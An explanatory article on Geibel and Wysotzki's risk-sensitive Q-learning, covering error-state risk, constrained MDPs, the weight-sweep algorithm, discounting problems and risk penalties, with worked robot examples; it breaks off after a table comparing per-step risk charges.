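# Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning with a Weighted Risk Term: the Method of Geibel and Wysotzki

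## Error states, risk and the constrained problem

Risk-sensitive Q-learning with a weighted risk term is a reinforcement-learning method for tasks in which some situations count as errors, such as a chemical plant exploding, a robot falling off a ledge or a tank overflowing. Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki designed it in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005) for users who can say how large a chance of error they will accept. The agent learns each action's expected reward and the probability that it will end in an error, and it chooses actions by a weighted difference of the two. Geibel's earlier *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001) had set out the idea, calling the errors "fatal states".

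### Reinforcement learning and Q-learning

In reinforcement learning an agent, usually a program, learns from the consequences of its own actions. For example, a robot might carry parcels across a raised platform with an open ledge along one side. At each time step the robot is in a state x, here its position on the platform. It takes an action u, a move in some direction, and ends up in a new state x′. A wheel may slip, so the action determines only the probabilities of the possible next states. Each move earns a numerical reward r, say 10 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. If those probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, the task is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

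The return R is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 3.5 to the return at γ = 0.9 and the full 10 at γ = 1. Many tasks are divided into episodes, each of which runs from a starting state to a terminal state.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomised policy draws its action by chance. Since the environment is random, even a deterministic policy produces different returns on different runs. The value V(x) of a state x under a policy is the average return when the agent starts in x and follows the policy.

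Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1989, finds a policy of maximum value without a model of the environment. The agent keeps a number Q(x, u) for each pair of state and action, its running estimate of the return it will get if it takes u in x and then acts as well as it can. After each move it corrects the estimate:

Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) Q(x, u) + α (r + γ max Q(x′, u′))

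The maximum runs over the actions u′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate. Suppose the robot's estimate for "move left" in some square is 5, the move brings no reward, and the best action in the next square has an estimate of 8. With γ = 0.9, the new experience gives an estimate of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and with α = 0.1 the old estimate rises from 5 to 5.22. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores the values separately, as in a table. An agent that has learned these values acts greedily, taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

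This procedure does not track falls. When the robot in the example goes over the ledge, it loses a delivery worth 10 points, and that loss is its only incentive to stay away.

### The definition of risk

Geibel and Wysotzki begin by marking a set of states, Φ, as error states. All of them are terminal: once the agent enters one, its control of the process is over. There may also be harmless terminal states, such as the square where the robot hands over its parcel. The risk ρ(x) of a state under a policy is then the probability that a run which starts in x and follows the policy ends in an error state:

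ρ(x) = P(some later or present state lies in Φ, given the start x)

An error state has risk 1, and a harmless terminal state has risk 0. The risk of any other state depends on the policy.

Suppose the short route to the delivery point takes ten steps along the ledge, and at each step the robot has a 2% chance of slipping over. It gets through all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.817, so the risk at the start of the route is about 18%. With five steps left, the risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, a little under 10%. The risk on this route is the same whether a delivery is worth 10 points or 10,000, because the calculation does not use the reward.

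In automated planning, Fulkerson, Littman and Keim proposed a related measure in 1998, the "safety" of a plan, which is the probability of reaching a goal state. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that safety equals 1 minus risk in an episodic task where every run ends either at a goal or in an error. This equality fails when runs can end some other way or never end. For example, a robot that drives in circles in the middle of the platform for ever has a risk of 0 and also a safety of 0.

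### Variance, worst cases and exponential utility

Most researchers who wrote about risk in reinforcement learning before 2005 defined it differently, as the spread of the return around its average. They did so because a policy with a good average return can still turn out badly on a given run.

The simplest way to do this comes from portfolio theory, where an investor maximises the expected return minus a multiple of its variance, E(R) − k·Var(R). A closely related criterion, exponential utility, goes back to Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They maximised the certain equivalent of the reward, that is, the sure amount a decision maker would accept in place of the gamble. In the notation that Geibel and Wysotzki use, the quantity is

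U = (1/β) log E(e^(βR))

and for small β it comes to roughly E(R) + (β/2)·Var(R). A negative β therefore penalises variance and a positive β rewards it. If one policy returns 10 for certain and another returns 0 or 20 with equal chances, both have an expected return of 10, but at β = −0.01 the second is worth only about 9.5.

Worst-case control is stricter and looks for the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a counterpart to Q-learning for this purpose, called Q̂-learning. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce one of Heger's examples, which compares two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ, but on a bad run it yields 44 + 2γ. The second yields 310 + 2γ every time. Ordinary Q-learning chooses the first because its expected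 return is one point higher. The worst-case criterion chooses the second, which most people would probably prefer too. But the criterion ignores how unlikely the worst case is. García and Fernández cite a 2003 test by Gaskett, in a simulated world with a cliff and unreliable movement, where Q̂-learning was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Heger also proposed a milder version that ignores bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen threshold α.

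Geibel and Wysotzki object to all of these criteria because a return with little spread can still come with a large probability of disaster. In the ledge example, ignoring the discount, a robot that always drives straight over the edge collects nothing, so the variance of its return is zero, but its risk is 1. A robot that takes the short route collects 10 on about 82% of its runs and 0 on the rest, which gives an expected return of 8.17 and a variance of about 15. The robot that always falls is therefore the more cautious of the two by variance alone, and the mean-variance criterion with k = 1 also ranks it higher, since 8.17 − 15 is less than 0. A small enough k would reverse this ranking, but only because the average return would then outweigh the variance term, which would still favour driving over the edge.

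In a small grid world with error states along two sides, Geibel and Wysotzki observed that a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible. The worst-case criterion was also of no use, because all policies had the same worst outcome. They supported this argument by testing their method on a tank-control task against one that ties risk to the variability of the return.

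García and Fernández agree, and add three criticisms of variance. It penalises unusually good returns as much as unusually bad ones, it can understate rare but very severe events, and optimising mean minus variance in an MDP is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Return-based notions of risk are still reasonable for the problems they came from, since an investor's loss is exactly what the return measures. Finance also has notions of "downside risk" that count only shortfalls below a target. These avoid penalising good returns, but they are still defined on the return. When the danger is a property of the state, such as a pressure beyond its limit or a robot inside an obstacle, the return may not reflect it at all. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore present their method as one for a different class of problem, which seems the right way to read it.

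### Risk as a second value function

Q-learning estimates expected sums of rewards. Geibel and Wysotzki make a small change to the MDP so that the probability of ever entering an error state can be written as such an expected sum. Otherwise, the agent would need a separate method to learn this probability.

Geibel and Wysotzki add an extra state, η, in which nothing happens and which the agent cannot leave. From any terminal state, whether or not it is an error state, the next step takes the agent to η. They also add a risk signal, r̄, separate from the reward, which is 1 on the step from an error state to η and 0 on every other step. The risk signal is therefore 1 exactly once in a run that includes an error and never in a run without one.

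The proof that this recovers the risk takes a few lines. Add up the risk signal over a run, without any discount. The total is 1 if the run leads to an error state and 0 if it does not, so it is a random quantity with only two possible results, a Bernoulli variable. The expectation of a Bernoulli variable equals the probability of the result 1, because 1 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = q. Here q is the probability that the run ends in an error state, which is the definition of the risk. Hence

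ρ(x) = E(r̄₀ + r̄₁ + r̄₂ + …)

for a run that starts in x.

Geibel and Wysotzki say they introduce the extra state for technical reasons. It ensures that the agent receives the 1 only once. If the agent stayed in the error state and received a 1 at every step, the sum would grow without limit and would measure how long ago the accident happened. The extra state also allows the signal to come when the agent leaves the error state, so a run that begins in an error state has a total of 1, as the definition requires. A signal on entry would miss that case, because the agent never enters the state it starts in.

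On the ledge, the robot falls at the first step with probability 2%, at the second with probability 0.98 × 2%, or 1.96%, at the third with about 1.92%, and so on. The ten figures add up to 18.3%, in agreement with 1 − 0.98¹⁰. They fall short of ten times 2% because a robot that has already gone over cannot fall again. The absence of a discount matters as well. With a discount factor of 0.9 on the risk signal, the same calculation would give about 11%, a number that puts less weight on later falls and is no longer the probability of a fall. (García and Fernández print the formula with the discount factor γ in it; in the original the factor for the risk is fixed at 1.)

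Once the risk is written as an expected sum, it follows the same one-step rule as a value. The risk of a state is the average of the risks of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. With ten steps to go, the robot has a 2% chance of moving to a state of risk 1 and a 98% chance of moving to the state with nine steps to go, whose risk is 16.6%. Its risk is therefore 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.166, which is 18.3% again. So the agent can keep a second table, Q̄(x, u), for the risk of taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards, and learn it from experience much as it learns Q. Geibel had already used a variant of Q-learning in 2001 to find minimum-risk policies in this way.

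García and Fernández point out a drawback of this construction. The risk signal is 0 until the agent enters an error state, so an agent that learns only from experience must visit error states repeatedly before its risk estimates are meaningful. These visits use computing time in a simulator and can destroy robots on a real platform.

### Maximum value within a risk limit

With a value and a risk for every policy, one could simply look for the policy with the least risk. That is seldom what anyone wants, because the robot is safest when it stays parked. Geibel and Wysotzki instead let the user choose a risk limit ω, a number between 0 and 1, and pose this problem:

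maximise the average value over the starting states, subject to ρ(x) ≤ ω for every starting state x of interest.

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. A feasible policy may not exist. If the platform is so slippery that even the safest policy has a risk of 8%, no policy can meet a limit of 5%. Feasibility also depends on which starting states the limit applies to. A user may require the limit to hold only from a single state where every run begins, or from every state that is not an error state, including squares right beside the ledge. The second requirement is much harder to meet.

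An alternative is to use standard Q-learning with a large negative reward for error states. Geibel and Wysotzki grant that an optimal policy will then generally avoid those states, but they object that the user does not know how large the remaining risk is and cannot specify a limit on it.

The robot could also take a second route through the middle of the platform, which is longer but carries no chance of a fall. Because the parcel arrives late, the delivery is worth 6 points. The ledge route has an expected return of 8.17, so without a penalty the robot takes it. With a penalty of M points for a fall, the expected return on the ledge route becomes 8.17 − 0.183M, which drops below 6 once M passes about 11.9. The robot therefore falls on 18% of its runs if the penalty is 10, the full value of a delivery, but never falls if the penalty is 12. A designer could not predict this from the penalty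 without already knowing the 18% chance of a fall, and doubling all the delivery rewards would double the threshold. A risk limit of 5% excludes the ledge route whatever a delivery is worth.

Their second reason is more of a moral one. In the chemical plant the return stands for the yield, and it seems inappropriate to them to treat an explosion that may kill people as a deduction from the yield. This argument is weaker than the first, because any risk limit above zero also allows some explosions for the sake of yield. However, the limit is a stated probability that others can inspect and dispute, and no one has to decide how much yield a death is equivalent to.

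An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but under a risk limit the best policy may have to choose actions at random. This makes the constrained problem harder for any learning method. Suppose the limit is 5% and applies only at the start. The ledge route is too risky, so the best deterministic choice between the two routes is the middle one, worth 6. But a robot that chooses at random, taking the ledge on 27 runs in 100, has an overall risk just under 5% and an expected return of about 6.6. On the runs that take the ledge it still faces the full 18% risk, which some users would regard as breaking the limit. In general the best policy may also depend on the starting state and change with time. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) showed in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that little randomness is needed when all the criteria share one discount factor. If a feasible policy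 exists under a single constraint, some optimal policy picks at random between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic in all others.

Geibel and Wysotzki's problem, with its limit on risk, is a special case of a constrained MDP. The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others within limits. In Geibel and Wysotzki's problem, the objective is the return, the constrained cost is the sum of the risk signal, and the limit is ω.

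A constrained MDP normally limits an expected cost, so single runs can far exceed the limit even when the expected cost is within it. A user may care more about the probability that any one run breaks the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (Geibel, 2006) treats both kinds of requirement. The risk signal is a special case in which the two are equivalent, because its total over a run is either 0 or 1, and the expectation of that total is the probability of entering an error state.

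Existing methods for constrained MDPs could not easily be applied to this problem. Dynamic programming needs a known model of the environment, and according to Geibel and Wysotzki it does not extend to continuous states such as the level of liquid in a tank. Feinberg and Shwartz's algorithm handles two criteria with different discount factors, as value and risk have here, but it requires both factors to be below 1, and the risk is a probability only when its factor is exactly 1. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore gave up the guarantee of an optimal solution and used a heuristic that learns from experience. The agent maximises a weighted combination of value and risk, and the method searches over the weight for a policy within the risk limit.

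## The learning algorithm of Geibel and Wysotzki

The algorithm has two loops. The inner loop learns a policy for a fixed weight ξ. The outer loop starts at ξ = 0, where only the risk counts, and raises the weight in small steps until the policy exceeds the risk limit. In 2001, Geibel had combined a weighted criterion with a heuristic search for the weight.

### Two tables and one ranking of actions

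The agent keeps one table, Q(x, u), for the return and a second, Q̄(x, u), for the risk, both under its current policy. Geibel and Wysotzki combine the two into a score,

S(x, u) = ξ Q(x, u) − Q̄(x, u)

and the greedy action in a state is the one with the highest score.

Suppose the robot stands on a square beside the ledge and can either go on along the edge or turn inward. Going on promises more return, at a higher risk:

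| Action | Q | Q̄ | Score at ξ = 0 | Score at ξ = 0.02 | Score at ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 8 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Inward | 5 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

At the two smaller weights the robot turns inward, and at 0.1 it goes along the edge. The preference changes at ξ ≈ 0.047, where the edge route's 3 extra points of return, multiplied by ξ, offset its 14 extra percentage points of risk.

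If two actions have the same score, the agent takes the one with the higher Q. This rule matters most at ξ = 0. A robot that stays parked has a risk of 0, and so does a robot that delivers its parcel through the middle of the platform. Without the tie-break, nothing would make the robot prefer the delivery. The minimum-risk policy therefore uses the reward only to settle exact ties. In practice, ties occur mainly between actions with no risk, because a risk estimate that starts at 0 stays there if no error ever follows. Two actions that both have a true risk of 8% will almost never have identical estimates, so chance decides between them. When ξ is above 0, the rule picks the riskier of two tied actions if their Q values differ, because the scores can only be equal if a higher risk offsets the higher Q.

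The tie-break also satisfies a technical requirement. Geibel and Wysotzki based the inner loop partly on *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, in which Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari extended Q-learning in 1998 to agents that keep a list of numbers for each action and compare the lists by a fixed ordering. In their example, a donkey stands between two plates of food that thieves may steal. It compares policies first by the food eaten, up to the amount it needs to survive, and then by the number of dishes stolen, with fewer being better. Their theory requires an ordering that ranks any two different lists. Geibel and Wysotzki need the tie-break to meet this requirement because different pairs of Q and Q̄ can have the same score. If two actions have the same ξQ − Q̄ and the same Q, they must also have the same Q̄, so only identical pairs tie.

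### The two updates

After each move the agent knows the old state x, the action u, the reward r, the risk signal r̄ and the new state x′. It finds the greedy action u* in x′ and then corrects both tables:

Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) Q(x, u) + α (r + γ Q(x′, u*))

Q̄(x, u) ← (1 − α) Q̄(x, u) + α (r̄ + γ̄ Q̄(x′, u*))

Here γ̄ is the discount factor for the risk. It equals 1 if Q̄ is to estimate a true probability.

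Suppose the robot has just moved onto the square in the table above. The move brought no reward and no error, and the old estimates for that move were Q = 6 and Q̄ = 0.10. Let α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and γ̄ = 1. At ξ = 0.02 the greedy next action is to turn inward, so the new experience gives a return of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and a risk of 0.01. Q falls from 6 to 5.85 and Q̄ falls from 0.10 to 0.091. At ξ = 0.1 the greedy next action is to go along the edge, which gives a return of 7.2 and a risk of 0.15, so Q rises to 6.12 and Q̄ to 0.105. The same experience can lower both estimates at one weight and raise them at another because the greedy next action depends on the weight.

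Both updates must use the same next action u*. If each table used its own best action, Q would be updated with the 8 points from the edge and Q̄ with the 1% risk from the inward route. At ξ = 0.02, this pair has a score of 0.15, while the two real actions score 0.01 and 0.09. The robot would be planning for a nonexistent route that combines the return of the edge with the safety of the inward route.

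While learning, the agent must sometimes try actions that look bad to find out whether it has misjudged them. The updates use the greedy action u* even when the agent takes a different action next. Q̄ therefore estimates the risk of the greedy policy, and the agent may enter error states more often than Q̄ indicates while it is still exploring.

From an error state, the agent has only a dummy action, which leads to the extra state η and gives a risk signal of 1. The first time the robot goes over the ledge, it learns that Q̄ for this dummy action is 1. The move that took it over the ledge receives part of that 1 only at a later fall, when the update uses the new table entry. The designer can make this first fall unnecessary by setting the entry to 1 at the start. After that, the risk spreads backwards one move at a time, as a reward does in ordinary Q-learning.

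### Raising the weight

Geibel and Wysotzki start the outer loop at ξ = 0 and let the agent learn until its greedy policy is reasonably stable. This policy approximately minimizes risk, so its risk shows whether the problem has a solution. Some policy has the lowest possible risk in every state at once. If this minimum-risk policy exceeds the limit ω in some starting state of interest, every other policy does too, and the user has to accept a higher limit or change the equipment.

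If the limit holds, the agent raises ξ by a small amount ε and learns again, starting from the tables of the previous round. It continues until the risk in a state of interest exceeds ω:

```
ξ ← 0; fill both tables with starting values
repeat:
    α ← 1
    repeat:
        take an action u in state x, usually the greedy one
        observe r, r̄ and the next state x′
        u* ← action with the highest ξQ(x′,·) − Q̄(x′,·),
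             ties to the higher Q
        update Q(x,u) and Q̄(x,u) with u*
        lower α
    until the greedy policy is stable
    if the risk exceeds ω in a state of interest:
        if ξ = 0: report that no policy meets the limit
        else: return the policy of the previous round
        stop
    store the policy; ξ ← ξ + ε
```

In the earlier example of the two routes, the ledge route has an expected return of 8.17 and a risk of 18.3%, and the middle route has a return of 6 and no risk. Suppose the risk limit is 5% and ε = 0.02. At ξ = 0 the robot takes the middle route. If it could also stay parked, the tie-break would still select the middle route. The robot keeps to this route at ξ = 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. At ξ = 0.10 the ledge route scores 0.817 − 0.183 = 0.634 and the middle route scores 0.600, so the robot switches to the ledge route. The risk at the start is now 18.3%,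 which is above the limit, so the loop stops and returns the policy from ξ = 0.08.

With a limit of 20%, the ledge route would also pass the test. Increasing the weight ξ further would not make the robot's route riskier, so the loop would never end. An implementation therefore needs a maximum ξ at which it stops.

The agent keeps its tables from one round to the next because a small change in ξ usually changes the best action in only a few states. But it also resets the learning rate to 1 for each new weight and then lowers it again, which partly undoes the benefit. With α = 1, an update replaces the old entry with a single sample. If the robot slips during that sample, its risk estimate for the move jumps from 2% to 100% and comes down only as further samples arrive. The old tables still help because each sample includes the old entry for the next state, so the robot does not have to relearn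 that the far end of the ledge leads to a delivery.

Geibel and Wysotzki call the algorithm a heuristic and say that the user need not choose ξ, since the algorithm finds it from the limit. But the user still chooses ε, and a suitable value depends on the scale of the rewards. If every delivery were worth ten times as much, the robot would change routes at ξ ≈ 0.0084, and the first step of 0.02 would overshoot that value. This does no harm in the example, which has only two routes. On a platform with many possible routes, a large step can skip a policy with a risk of 4% and a good return.

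Stopping at the first violation also relies on risk and return both rising with ξ, which is true of exact solutions but not always of learned ones. In their tank-control experiments, Geibel and Wysotzki got better results by choosing the feasible weight whose policy had the highest value instead of the largest feasible weight.

### Convergence with equal discount factors

Each round of the outer loop relies on the inner loop having found a good policy for that round's weight. Whether it does depends mostly on the two discount factors.

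If γ and γ̄ are equal, the inner loop is ordinary Q-learning in another form. Multiply the update for Q by ξ and subtract the update for Q̄:

S(x, u) ← (1 − α) S(x, u) + α (ξr − r̄ + γ S(x′, u*))

Since u* is the action with the highest score in x′, this is the standard Q-learning update for an agent whose reward is ξr − r̄. The criterion ξV − ρ is therefore an ordinary expected return, and it ranks policies the same way as the expected return when each error subtracts 1/ξ from the reward r. If the discount factor is below 1, the scores converge by the theorem of Watkins and Dayan under its usual conditions, which include a learning rate that decreases at a suitable rate.

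The guarantee covers the scores but not the tables Q and Q̄ separately. If one action is clearly best in every state, the greedy policy eventually stops changing, and Q and Q̄ converge to that policy's return and risk. If two actions have the same score in the limit, small errors in the estimates can make the agent switch between them for a long time. The score hardly changes, but Q̄ may swing between two quite different risks, and the outer loop's stopping test uses Q̄.

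If both discount factors equal 1, convergence is harder to prove because the undiscounted sums could grow without limit. Geibel and Wysotzki rely here on a convergence proof by Tsitsiklis in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (1994), which holds under more general conditions than earlier proofs. For undiscounted tasks with an absorbing end state, his proof still assumes that the estimates stay bounded. In *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path*, Yu and Bertsekas removed that assumption for the most common models of this kind.

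The usual models require that the agent can reach a terminal state and that a policy which never reaches one has an infinitely bad return. A robot that drives in circles forever violates the second condition if moves carry no penalty. A small penalty for every move fixes this when the weight ξ is above 0, but at ξ = 0 the score excludes all reward, including the penalty. The starting values of the risk table then matter. Suppose they are all 0.5, and the robot can move back and forth between two safe squares. Each update for one square copies the 0.5 from the other, so neither estimate falls to the true risk of 0. Starting the risk table at 0 avoids this problem.

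### Discounted reward and undiscounted risk

Geibel's original problem had a discounted value and an undiscounted risk. This combination is natural, since a user often prefers early rewards to late ones but wants the risk to be a real probability. It is also the combination for which the inner loop may fail to converge.

The ranking of two routes can reverse within a single step. On the square beside the ledge, with ξ = 0.05, going along the edge scores 0.05 × 8 − 0.15 = 0.25 and turning inward scores 0.05 × 5 − 0.01 = 0.24, so the robot goes along the edge. Seen from the square before it, with γ = 0.9 and γ̄ = 1, the two returns are discounted to 7.2 and 4.5, while the risks are still 15% and 1%. The edge now scores 0.21 and the inward route 0.215. The better plan from the earlier square is therefore to turn inward on the next one, but when the robot gets there it goes along the edge.

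A reward n steps ahead has weight ξγⁿ in the criterion, while an error has weight 1 no matter how far ahead it is. With γ = 0.9, the weight on the reward falls to about a tenth of ξ after 22 steps. A plan that is optimal from the start therefore becomes more cautious as time passes. The theorem of Gabor and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires the better of two continuations to remain at least as good when viewed from one step earlier. They also note that weighting the two values gives a different criterion from weighting the immediate rewards exactly when the discount factors differ.

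This can prevent the inner loop from converging. Suppose a robot works at a sorting station beside the ledge. At each step it can go home, which ends the episode safely and earns 8 points, or sort one more parcel for 1.9 points. After sorting, it has a 90% chance of still being at the station, an 8% chance of ending its shift harmlessly, and a 2% chance of falling off the ledge. The reward is discounted by a factor of 0.9, the risk is not discounted, and ξ = 0.07.

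| Plan | Return V | Risk ρ | ξV − ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 8.00 | 0% | 0.560 |
| Sort once, then go home | 8.38 | 2% | 0.567 |
| Sort three times, then go home | 8.94 | 5.4% | 0.571 |
| Always sort | 10.00 | 20% | 0.500 |

If the robot's current policy is to go home, sorting once and then going home scores 0.567 in its tables, while going home immediately scores 0.560, so sorting becomes the greedy action. But the robot faces the same choice at the next step, so its new policy is to always sort. Once the tables reflect that policy, sorting scores 0.500 and going home scores 0.560, and the robot switches back. Neither policy is greedy with respect to its own tables, so the learning doesn't converge. A smaller learning rate slows the switching but doesn't stop it.

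The best plan is to sort three times and then go home, which requires the robot to count its steps. A stationary policy cannot do this because it applies the same rule at every time step. Even a stationary policy that chooses at random each time reaches only about 0.565. Feinberg and Shwartz proved a related general result in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*. When a criterion adds up returns with different discount factors, there may be no stationary policy that comes close to the optimum, even with finitely many states and actions and even if the policy may randomise. There is, however, an optimal policy that depends on the time step for a while and is stationary after that. Their theorem concerns discount factors below 1, but the sorting robot's best plan has the same form, since it is always to go home from the fourth step on.

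Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, describe a solution that makes the time step part of the state. This turns the problem into a standard one but requires a much larger table. A platform with 100 squares and episodes of up to 200 steps would need 20,000 states, and the robot would have to learn about each square separately for every time step at which it might arrive there.

Learning can also settle on a bad policy. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a person who chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and the person adds up the two returns. Working every day is worth 3.00, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, so the person plays today. The same choice recurs each day,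 so the person ends up playing every day, which is worth only 1.00. An agent that learned this task with one table for work and one for play, and with a shared greedy action, would keep choosing play. If it expects to play from tomorrow on, working today is worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, less than the 1.00 for playing. Its estimates therefore converge to the worse of the two constant policies. Pitis proves that no ordinary reward can represent such a sum in general when the discount factors differ, and notes that the difficulty goes away when they are equal.

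*Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2022) also describes endless switching, in a related setting and with a different cause. Its agent applies the limit directly. In each state it takes the action with the highest discounted return among those whose estimated probability of failure is within the limit. In the paper's example the agent moves left or right, left brings the higher return, and the limit is 0.85. While the policy is to go right, a single move to the left seems to have a failure probability of about 0.82, so the agent switches to left. But going left every time has a failure probability of about 0.89, so it switches back. The switching is caused by the hard limit and not by a weighted sum, so the example is no direct evidence about Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm. But the agent makes the same mistake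 as the sorting robot, since it judges a permanent change of policy by the effect of one deviation. Lee and colleagues add that some settings of the learning parameters make the switching look like ordinary noise.

Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that their algorithm may oscillate in this way, and describe the policies it moves between as sensible. This fits the sorting robot, whose two policies are both defensible, but the oscillation makes the outer loop's decision about whether to stop less reliable. If the limit is 10%, going home passes and always sorting fails, so the decision depends on which policy the algorithm has when the round ends.

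### Discounted risk and its price

The remedy that Geibel and Wysotzki propose is to discount the risk by the same factor as the reward. The agent then learns

ρ_γ(x) = E(r̄₀ + γr̄₁ + γ²r̄₂ + …)

in place of the risk, and the convergence guarantee for equal discount factors applies again. Since the risk signal is never negative, the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk.

The discounted risk can be far lower than the probability of reaching an error state. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of reaching an error state at step 100 and no other chance of an error. A discount factor of 0.99 multiplies this probability by 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the discounted risk is about 7%. A user who compared this number with a limit of 10% would accept the policy, even though it fails 20% of the time.

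The sorting robot shows both effects. If the risk is also discounted by a factor of 0.9, the discounted risk of always sorting is about 9.5%. At ξ = 0.07, always sorting then scores 0.70 − 0.095 = 0.605, which is higher than the 0.560 for going home, so the switching stops. The robot now always sorts, but its true risk is still 20%.

Geibel and Wysotzki therefore suggest that the agent learn with the discounted risk and that the outer loop use the true risk to decide when to stop. This requires a third table, which the agent updates with the same greedy action but without a discount. For the sorting robot with a limit of 10%, the sweep would raise ξ to about 0.047, where the robot changes from going home to always sorting. The third table would then show a risk of 20%, which exceeds the limit, so the algorithm would return the policy of going home.

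This keeps the user from accepting a policy that breaks the limit, as long as the third table is accurate. But the agent still chooses its actions by the discounted risk, so it does not look for policies with a low true risk. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 20% chance of an error at step 100 counts as 7%, while a 10% chance at step 10 counts as 9%. Even at ξ = 0, the agent therefore prefers the policy that fails twice as often. If the limit is 15%, the sweep stops in its first round because this policy's true risk is 20%, and the algorithm reports that no policy meets the limit, although the other one does. The feasibility check at ξ = 0 is reliable only when the agent learns with the true risk.

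Discounting distorts the risk more when errors lie further ahead. On the ten-step ledge route, a discount factor of 0.99 lowers the risk only from 18.3% to 17.3%, but in a task that runs for hundreds of steps, the same factor means that late errors barely count. Geibel and Wysotzki also mention a case in which the discounted risk is exact. If 1 − γ is the probability that the process ends harmlessly at each step, for instance because the operator switches the machine off, then the discounted risk is the true risk of that process. With γ = 0.99, this describes a machine that runs for about 100 steps on average. This interpretation is accurate only to the extent that 1 − γ matches the real chance of a shutdown at each step, and designers often choose γ for other reasons, such as faster learning.

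In his 2006 paper, Geibel dropped unequal discount factors, calling applications that need them relatively rare and very difficult to solve. He used one discount factor and a single table, which ordinary Q-learning fills using the weighted reward ξr + (1 − ξ)c. Here c is a cost written as a negative number, and ξ lies between 0 and 1. Apart from the scale of ξ, this is the 2005 criterion with equal discount factors. A weight of 0.07 in ξV − ρ corresponds to about 0.065 in the later form. The single table is simpler, but it no longer stores the risk separately, so the user has to measure the risk of each finished policy in test runs.

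## How a risk estimate can enter the reward

Geibel's 2006 version builds the cost into the reward, but the 2005 algorithm of Geibel and Wysotzki leaves the reward unchanged. Its agent learns return and risk in two separate tables and subtracts the risk only when it ranks actions. Summaries often wrongly describe the 2005 algorithm as Q-learning with the risk subtracted from the reward. An agent that subtracted the risk from the reward at every step would count the same possible accident many times, because the risk of a state is the probability of an accident at any point in the rest of the run.

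### One penalty of 1/ξ for each error

It is possible to move the risk into the reward without changing which policies are best. If return and risk have the same discount factor γ, the weighted criterion is the expected return for the reward ξr − r̄, where ρ is the discounted risk if γ is below 1. Dividing by a positive number does not change which policy comes out highest, so for any ξ above 0 the agent can equally well maximise

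V − ρ/ξ = E[(r₀ − r̄₀/ξ) + γ(r₁ − r̄₁/ξ) + γ²(r₂ − r̄₂/ξ) + …]

The risk signal is 1 only once in a run with an error, so this is the original return with 1/ξ subtracted once for each error, where 1/ξ is the multiplier λ.

The example of the robot with two routes confirms this. The robot switched routes at a weight of ξ ≈ 0.084 and gave up the ledge at a penalty of about 11.9 points, which is 1/ξ.

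In a grid-world experiment where reaching a goal earned 1 point, Geibel and Wysotzki's search stopped at ξ = 0.64, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.56 points for each error. The conversion is approximate because that run combined a discounted return with an undiscounted risk. They obtained the same policy when they repeated the experiment with the discounted risk.

The timing of the penalty also matters slightly. The risk signal comes one step after the agent enters the error state, so it is discounted by one more factor of γ. For an exact match, a penalty deducted on entry should be γ/ξ, which at γ = 0.9 is 1.41 instead of 1.56. If the return is discounted and the risk is not, no fixed penalty works, because the penalty would have to grow by about 11% per step at γ = 0.9.

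### Charging the risk at every step

A penalty that comes only with the accident is slow to influence the decisions that led to it. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar criticism of most existing methods, which penalise a policy only after it has violated a constraint and so give it no incentive to stay clear of the constraint beforehand. If the agent already has a risk estimate ρ̂, an obvious remedy is to penalise risk at every step by replacing the reward r with r − λρ̂(x).

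Suppose a robot takes ten steps to reach a narrow gap, the only danger on its route, and falls there on 10% of its runs. The risk is 10% at each of the ten steps, because nothing before the gap changes it. The robot is therefore penalized 0.1λ ten times, or λ in total, even on the runs where it gets through, whereas the true expected penalty is 0.1λ.

The error would be harmless if it inflated every policy's penalty by the same factor, but it depends on how long the robot takes. Suppose the robot can also rush at the gap, which takes only two steps but leads to a fall on 30% of its runs:

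| Behaviour | Steps before the gap | Risk | Total of the step charges | Expected one-time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 10% | 1.0λ | 0.1λ |
| Rushing | 2 | 30% | 0.6λ | 0.3λ |

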